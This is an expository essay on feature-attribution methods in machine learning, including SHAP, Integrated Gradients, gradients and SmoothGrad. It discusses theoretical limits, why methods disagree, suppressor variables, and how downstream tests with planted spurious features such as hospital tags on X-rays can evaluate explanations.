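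Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to learn about the model and then testing for that directly. To find out whether a classifier depends on a tag, a researcher can change the tag, keep everything else fixed, and record the output each time. Researchers who plant spurious features already do this when they paste a tag on untagged images to confirm that the model learned to use it.

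In the terms of the hypothesis test, this can easily beat guessing. If the output never changes within the range of interest, no query will show a change, so the specificity is 100%. If the output differs on at least a share q of the range, k random queries will find a difference with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For q = 5%, 59 queries give a sensitivity of 95%. A smaller q requires more queries, and a model that responds only in a very narrow range could still go undetected.

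This takes little computation compared with some attribution methods. To explain pictures of handwritten digits, Raskutti and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 7,300 combinations of revealed pixels and 100 reference images. Evaluating every combination with every reference image takes 730,000 model outputs.

The main difficulty is knowing what to change. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so 59 queries per pixel would take about 3 million queries. Even that could miss a tag whose pixels have an effect only when they change together. There are about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and a tag has many more than two. Someone who suspects the tag can test it in minutes, but blinded participants don't know there is one. They might get the idea from a map, even if the map can't confirm it.

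The changed images also have to be realistic. Covering a tag with a grey square might change the output because the network's training images had no grey squares. Similarly, deleting random words from code misled the model that He et al. tested.

### Zero on every patient, but not unused

Later theorems have mostly extended these results instead of disputing them. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a model can use a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every patient in the data. This holds for the usual version of SHAP, which fills in hidden features without regard to the ones already revealed. Judging a feature by many predictions instead of one is therefore not enough to get around the results of Bilodeau and colleagues.

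Their counterexample uses data arranged in a ring, but a small table can show the same thing. Two features each take the values 1 to 4, and the table's entries are the model's outputs. The data contain only the eight combinations in bold, all equally common.

| | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 2 | Feature 2 = 3 | Feature 2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 = 1** | **−1** | **−1** | 3 | 3 |
| **Feature 1 = 2** | −3 | **1** | **1** | −3 |
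| **Feature 1 = 3** | 3 | 3 | **−1** | **−1** |
| **Feature 1 = 4** | **1** | −3 | −3 | **1** |

On the data, feature 1 alone determines the output, which is −1 when feature 1 is odd and 1 when it is even. Take the top left cell. SHAP averages the effect of revealing feature 1 over two orders:

- Revealing feature 1 first moves the expected output from 0, the average over the data, to 1, the average of the top row. The effect is +1.
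- Revealing it second moves the expected output from 0, the average of the left column, to −1. The effect is −1.

The average is 0, and the same happens in all eight bold cells. Feature 2 gets the full score of −1 or 1 every time. The calculation goes wrong because the row and column averages include combinations that never occur in the data, where the model's outputs can be anything.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values that individual features take in the data, including combinations that never occur there, then the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere in this set of combinations. In the table, feature 1's scores of 2 or −2 in the unbold cells show that the model depends on it. A similar guarantee holds when the values are only small on average, and it extends to KernelSHAP. Applying it requires shuffling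 each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. The method suits tabular data better than images, since shuffling each pixel separately across X-rays would produce something close to noise.

Even exact SHAP values can seriously misrank the features behind a single prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) cites classifiers for which features with no influence on a prediction get higher scores than the most influential features. These errors come from the definition of SHAP values, not from the software that estimates them.

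### Does an explanation narrow down the model?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask a broader question than Bilodeau and colleagues. They consider someone who knows that a model belongs to some class of functions and knows its output for one input. Given an explanation of that output, this person can rule out every function in the class that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining functions are less flexible as a group than before.

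They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class F can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the xᵢ are n random data points. An explanation is informative if it makes this number smaller.

The output and gradient at one point fully determine a straight-line function, so the gradient is highly informative. But if the lines may have tiny wiggles, a function can have any gradient at that point and still follow almost any line. Knowing the gradient then rules out many functions without reducing what the rest can fit. The same argument shows that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs. They become informative if both the slope and its rate of change are limited.

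This fits with the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' analysis. Each smooth model has some range of input changes within which the gradient is a good guide, but without a limit on how fast the slope changes, nobody can tell from the gradient how wide that range is.

SHAP follows the same pattern, being uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth when n is large enough. Günther and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients might behave differently from the plain gradient because its path covers more of the input space, but they don't prove a result for it.

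The criterion is demanding. SHAP also counts as uninformative for models that add up a separate, arbitrarily deep tree for each feature. In such a model, a feature's SHAP value is exactly what the feature contributed to the prediction, compared with its average contribution, so a doctor could use it to see how much a tag raised one patient's risk score. The explanation is uninformative only in the sense that it doesn't restrict what the model could do with other patients.

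Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses unless the developer also vouches for something else, such as the model's simplicity. That standard is reasonable for an auditor who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how informative the explanations of actual networks are, because training doesn't pick functions at random from everything a network could represent. The researchers cite work showing that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, the kind of smoothness their positive results require.

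They also propose adding information to the explanation instead of restricting the model. A gradient becomes informative for any differentiable function with a limited slope if it comes with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. They think combining many explanations could also show whether a model uses a spurious feature when one explanation can't, but they leave the number required to future work.

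### When two features carry the same information

A spurious feature with a near-duplicate creates a different obstacle. If one hospital's X-rays have both a tag and a distinctive border, a classifier can use either. Retraining it from another random start may make it rely on the border instead of the tag without affecting its accuracy.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such correlated features, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. The core of the proof compares two equally good models, one that relies more on the tag and one that relies more on the border. A faithful ranking must put the tag first for the first model and the border first for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language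 for computer-verified mathematics.

A ranking can be faithful to one classifier without being stable across retrained models. That may be enough for someone checking only that classifier, but stability matters a great deal to a hospital that retrains its classifier every month and wants last month's check to remain valid.

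## Whether task tests settle the dispute better than agreement does

Someone with two conflicting maps can run more attribution methods and see which map more of the results match, or try both maps on a task with a known answer. Testing the maps on a task exposes errors better than checking whether methods agree. But a test can fail for several reasons, and only some of them mean the map was wrong.

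### What agreement can show

One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues accepted that attribution methods produce different numbers, but wanted them to agree on the most important features and their order. Agreement can be good evidence in other fields. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of computability. Logicians proposed three different definitions of a computable function, then proved them equivalent, which was a good reason to think that all three captured the same idea.

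Attribution methods often give different scores, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that they can't all define the same notion of importance. When two methods agree, they usually agree only on particular inputs, whereas the three definitions of computability agree on every function.

Attribution methods may agree perfectly and still not answer a person's question. The impossibility proof by Bilodeau and colleagues uses models that depend on a single feature, and all complete and linear methods with the same reference give that feature the same score. In a rich enough class of models, any such score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP could give a hospital tag exactly the same score without showing whether a slightly fainter tag would change the output. The theorem is about what people can learn from a score, whether or not methods agree, although Sarpong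 and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement is unavoidable.

Methods can also agree with each other and all mislead people. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe suppressors, features that carry no information about the target but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose the brightness of the lungs on an X-ray is a disease signal plus the film's exposure, while a blank corner shows the exposure alone. The best model subtracts the corner's brightness from the lungs'. If the lungs are at 3 and the corner is at 2, the model outputs 1. With an all-zero reference input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and gradient × input all give the lungs a score of 3 and the corner a score of −2, even though the corner by itself carries no information about the disease.

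Those scores correctly describe the model's formula, but across patients the output is unrelated to the corner's brightness. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the −2 that the model treats a bright corner as a sign of health. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyzes a similar two-feature example and finds that many common methods assign importance to the suppressor. Running more of these methods would only make the mistaken conclusion look better supported.

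Conversely, two methods can disagree when both are right. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated data from the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise

where X₂ is 2 on average. Take a person whose X₂ is exactly 2 and a network that has learned the formula perfectly. Integrated Gradients gives X₂ a score of 2 if the reference input is zero and a score of 0 if the reference input is the average person. The gradient is 1. All three are correct, because X₂ adds 2 to the output compared with zero, adds nothing compared with the average person, and would add 1 for each further unit.

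Changing the settings of a single method can have a similar effect. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites work in which an occlusion map's focus shifted with the size of the grey square used to cover parts of the image. The study argues that different reference inputs can suit different scientific questions.

### When a disagreement is informative

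By the rule that Sarpong and Commey propose, such disagreements are informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share settings. They recommend four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts.
2. Compare their reference inputs and their rules for hiding features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with more computation.
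4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks don't explain it.

These steps would prevent a lot of confusion. Many of the disagreements Krishna and colleagues measured were between methods that calculate different things, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

It is too strong, though, to blame every disagreement under different settings on the settings alone. If a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation must give the same scores when they use the same reference input. For min(x₁, x₂), they split the credit differently even then. The methods follow different paths, but their disagreement still proves that the two features interact. Methods that match in every setting are close to being the same calculation, so any disagreement between them is likely due to approximation error or a software bug and reveals little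 about the model.

Carefully analysing a disagreement between maps can therefore reveal something about a model's structure, but it doesn't show which map would help someone find a hospital tag.

### The argument for downstream tests

The case for downstream tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The task fixes the question, so nobody can excuse a failure by saying that the map answered a different one.
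2. The planted defect fixes the answer.
3. A map that leads to the wrong answer is therefore in error.

Freiesleben and König (2023) support something close to both premises in their philosophical paper on the field, *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* They complain that benchmarks for explanations usually lack a ground truth, and suggest that the purpose of an explanation can supply one. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that researchers need to define the task concretely.

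"Finding spurious features" is too vague a task to settle which question to ask about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues asked a much more precise question in their image experiments. They made 20 copies of an image, changing only one pixel by up to 10% of its range. They counted the model as sensitive to that pixel if its output varied more across these copies than it did in 80% of the same tests on 100 other images. Someone who wants to know what the model would do if the whole tag were removed needs a different test.

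All the methods were close to guessing on images. Integrated Gradients and SHAP compare the image with a reference that may be far away, which could explain their poor results. That explanation fits the gradient less well, because it measures the effect of tiny changes. Yet the researchers report similar results for changes from 50% of a pixel's range down to 1%. For even smaller changes, the computer's rounding hid any effect on the output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gradient would have succeeded with the tiny changes for which theory guarantees that it works.

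Even the answer to a precise question about the model may not tell users what they need to know. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that uses a protected attribute such as sex. A developer looking for unused inputs needs to know only whether the model uses the attribute, but a regulator also needs to know why, because the model may be using it to remove the attribute's influence from other information, as the X-ray model used the corner to remove the effect of exposure.

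Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can establish what a score means. They point out that nobody would run a benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median summarizes data better. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 960 thousand dollars, the median is 40 and the mean is 220. The median is better for describing a typical income, and the mean is better for estimating a large group's total income from its size. But Freiesleben and König note that once someone has specified a quantity to estimate, researchers can compare methods by how accurately they estimate it. A downstream test can show which map is better for a stated purpose, but someone has to choose that purpose first.

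A planted defect determines the correct answer only if the model learned to use the defect, and "use" can have more than one meaning. In the X-ray example, someone could brighten the corner with image-editing software, and the output would fall by 1 for each unit of brightness. Or they could retake the X-ray with a higher exposure, which would brighten the lungs and the corner equally and leave the output unchanged. Both are direct interventions, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the corner affects the output, so the researcher has to choose the one that matches the question.

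Tests with a known answer are also more useful for refuting claims than for confirming them. One clear failure refutes the claim that a method always finds hospital tags, but success with tags doesn't show that the method would find blur, or a tag that the model uses only when the lungs are hard to read. Haufe and colleagues likewise consider benchmarks in general useful for exposing failures but able to validate a method only partly.

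Failure on a task test doesn't prove that the map was wrong, even when both premises hold. The result of a test with human participants depends on more than the map, and the map may also be a correct answer to a different question from the one the researcher chose.

### What a failed test may mean

Suppose a classifier is thought to depend on a tag, but people who see its attribution maps reject it no more often than people who see no maps. The researcher should first confirm that the classifier depends on the tag, because if it doesn't, a map that does not highlight the tag is correct. If it does, the failure has four likely explanations: the map is wrong, it correctly answers a different question, people could not use it, or the study was too small. Each pair of explanations needs a different check to tell them apart.

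| Possible reasons | Check | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Map wrong, or right about another question | Change the input in the way the method's definition describes, and record the output | If the scores don't match the changes, the map is wrong |
| Map wrong, or people could not use it | Give another group an oracle explanation | If this group succeeds, the original map is the problem |
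| Map wrong, or study too small | Without participants, compare maps of models that use the tag and models that ignore it | If both highlight the tag equally, more participants won't help |
| Right about another question, or people could not use it | Erase the tag from many images, and compare the changes in output with the tag's scores | If the two match closely, the map answered the right question and people could not use it |
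| Right about another question, or study too small | Make the same comparison | If the two are unrelated, more participants won't help |
| People could not use it, or study too small | Calculate a confidence interval for the difference from the control condition | If the interval rules out any worthwhile benefit, people could not use it |

The oracle check also needs a large enough study. The one by Im and colleagues was so small that it could easily have missed a fairly large benefit from its oracle explanation.

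The comparison with models that ignore the tag measures false alarms. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends the same reasoning for research on the internal mechanisms of AI models. Researchers should ask how likely their method would be to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent. A method that highlights tags in every model cannot reveal that a model ignores them.

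*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests running the same method on the same network with random weights, which is an easy version of this check. The paper applies it to probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read information from a network's internal activity. The comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the effects in standard analyses much smaller. However, a network with random weights may still respond to a bright tag, so a map that highlights the tag there isn't necessarily wrong.

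### One test from start to finish

In a 2022 user study by Adebayo and colleagues, blinded participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 3 out of 5 to dog-breed classifiers that relied on a planted feature, so they did not clearly reject the classifiers.

The researchers had confirmed that these classifiers relied on the feature. The ratings differed significantly from those in the control condition, so the maps had some effect, but the published medians are too coarse to show its size.

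The false alarms suggest that the maps were part of the problem. On dog photographs with a hospital tag, SmoothGrad maps matched the mask almost as well for classifiers that ignored the tag as for classifiers that relied on it, so a highlighted tag gave participants little reason to conclude that the classifier depended on it. Gradient maps had the same weakness, so agreement between the two methods would not have helped.

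It is less clear whether the maps of the sound classifiers were wrong. Adding the tag changed fewer than 10% of these classifiers' predictions, but a class score can change without changing the prediction, and SmoothGrad measures the slope of the score. The researchers could check by changing the tag's pixels slightly and recording the classifiers' scores. The maps were wrong if the scores did not change. If the scores changed as the maps implied, the maps were right about the slope but unsuitable for finding a spurious feature.

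The study didn't include an oracle explanation either, so it can't show whether participants would have rejected the faulty classifiers if given a perfect map. They might not have, since people in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues accepted models they knew were biased. The result is good evidence against relying on SmoothGrad maps for this task, but explaining the failure would require both additional checks.

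### The best case for each view

The different-questions view is most convincing when a method fails one test and passes another on the same kind of data. Koenen and Wright found this with gradients. They trained small networks on simulated tables where they knew every feature's true effect. In one test, they measured whether a feature's scores rose and fell with its true effect across 1,000 cases. For continuous features, the correlations for the gradient and SmoothGrad varied widely around zero, which is no better than guessing, while Integrated Gradients did well.

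In another test, only 10 of the 20 features affected the outcome, and the researchers checked whether those 10 received the highest scores. When the effects were linear, the gradient and SmoothGrad were nearly perfect. Integrated Gradients, with the average case as its reference input, had clear weaknesses.

The ranking of attribution methods can reverse when the task changes, as a linear effect shows. If the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of a feature, the gradient is 3 for everyone, so it can't show that the feature contributes more for one person than for another. But it easily separates this feature from one with a gradient of 0. Integrated Gradients measures each person's difference from the average, so it scores the feature 0 for an average person even though the model depends on it. Similarly, in the user study by Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM lost its lead over gradient maps when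 the task changed from wolves and huskies to leaves.

Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different reference inputs. That fits many of their results, but it can't explain why the gradient differs from other methods, because the gradient has no reference input. Their data also had no correlated or interacting features, which can cause further disagreement.

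The best case for the error view is a map that highlights a feature the model demonstrably ignores. A tiny network can show this:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x)

The output is 0 for every x. For a positive x, ordinary backpropagation passes a signal of 1 back through the first unit and −1 through the second, which add up to 0. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal, so it gives x a score of 1. According to Sarpong and Commey, layer-wise relevance propagation can also credit a feature that has no effect on the output, depending on its rules for dividing the score.

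Freiesleben and König might not call even this score wrong. They list "XAI Methods can be Wrong" among the field's misconceptions, arguing that each method correctly describes whatever aspect of the model it describes. They were discussing cases where researchers had made such methods hide a model's behaviour, and they accept that these cases show the scores are very hard to interpret.

Guided Backpropagation describes how positive signals travel back through this network's units. But the claim that x mattered to the output is false for any change in x and any reference input. Someone checking a classifier for a spurious feature relies on that claim, so a correct calculation doesn't help them.

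### Can "another question" excuse any failure?

No test can count against an attribution map if every failure can be explained by saying that the map was meant to answer a different question. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticise the field for relying on intuition and attractive pictures instead of hypotheses that evidence could disprove. Haufe and colleagues argue that the paper that introduced LIME is circular because it never defines which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance.

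The natural reply is that researchers must state the question before running the test. Bordt and colleagues want every paper to name the specific questions its method can answer. Haufe and colleagues propose first finding out what users need to know and turning it into a formal problem, then designing a method and testing it on data with known answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls for clear criteria for success and failure.

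For a hospital tag, a researcher might write down two predictions:

- If erasing the tag lowers a classifier's pneumonia score by at least 0.2, at least half of the brightest 1% of pixels on the map will be on the tag.
- If erasing the tag changes the score by less than 0.01, fewer than 5% of those pixels will be on the tag.

A map fails the test if either prediction is wrong. The method's defenders can still argue that it was not designed to measure the effect of erasing a tag, but then they have to stop recommending it for that purpose.

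A test needs a stated question that comes from the user's problem, because a method can pass by definition if the question comes from its own formula. For example, when the reference input for Integrated Gradients is the same X-ray without the tag, the tag's scores always add up to the effect of erasing it. Checking this could expose a software error, but it couldn't show whether the method is useful.

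Researchers also have to choose the settings in advance, because trying many combinations raises the risk that one passes by luck. Suppose someone tries four methods with five reference inputs each, and each of the 20 combinations has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Maps from related methods are not independent, so the true figure would be different.

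Sarpong and Commey don't consider it a fault that scores depend on the reference input, as long as the researcher reports that input and doesn't present the scores as the only correct ones. That standard is too lenient for a downstream test, because a researcher could meet it by trying many reference inputs and reporting the one that passed.

### Is usefulness the only test that matters?

Another response is to judge a map only by whether it improves decisions, not by whether it is right. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, come close to this position. They value an explanation by the improvement it makes possible on a specified task, and measure three things: the best anyone could do with the explanation, how much of that potential is missing from people's own decisions, and how much people actually improve when they see it.

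Suppose people correctly judge 60% of classifiers as sound or faulty without maps and 65% with them, while an ideal reader of the same maps would judge 90% correctly. The maps could then improve accuracy by up to 30 points, but people gain only five, so better training or a clearer display might help. If the ideal reader scored only 66%, training could add at most one point. Comparing people with an ideal reader distinguishes maps that contain little useful information from maps that people use poorly, and it doesn't require deciding which attribution is correct.

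Researchers can sometimes measure usefulness without participants. Freiesleben and König argue that human studies are the right way to learn which explanations work for particular people, but that researchers can settle what counts as an explanation through conceptual analysis and mathematics. Haufe and colleagues warn against validating methods by human judgement alone. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it looks familiar.

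A map can also be useful without carrying information about the model. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, maps that highlighted the main object without using the classifier also helped people judge its labels on ordinary photographs. Such a map can reasonably help someone check whether a picture shows a dog, but not whether the classifier relies on a hospital tag, because it would look the same for every classifier. Researchers can guard against this by showing participants the same images with both sound and faulty models, since a map made without the model can't help anyone tell the models apart.
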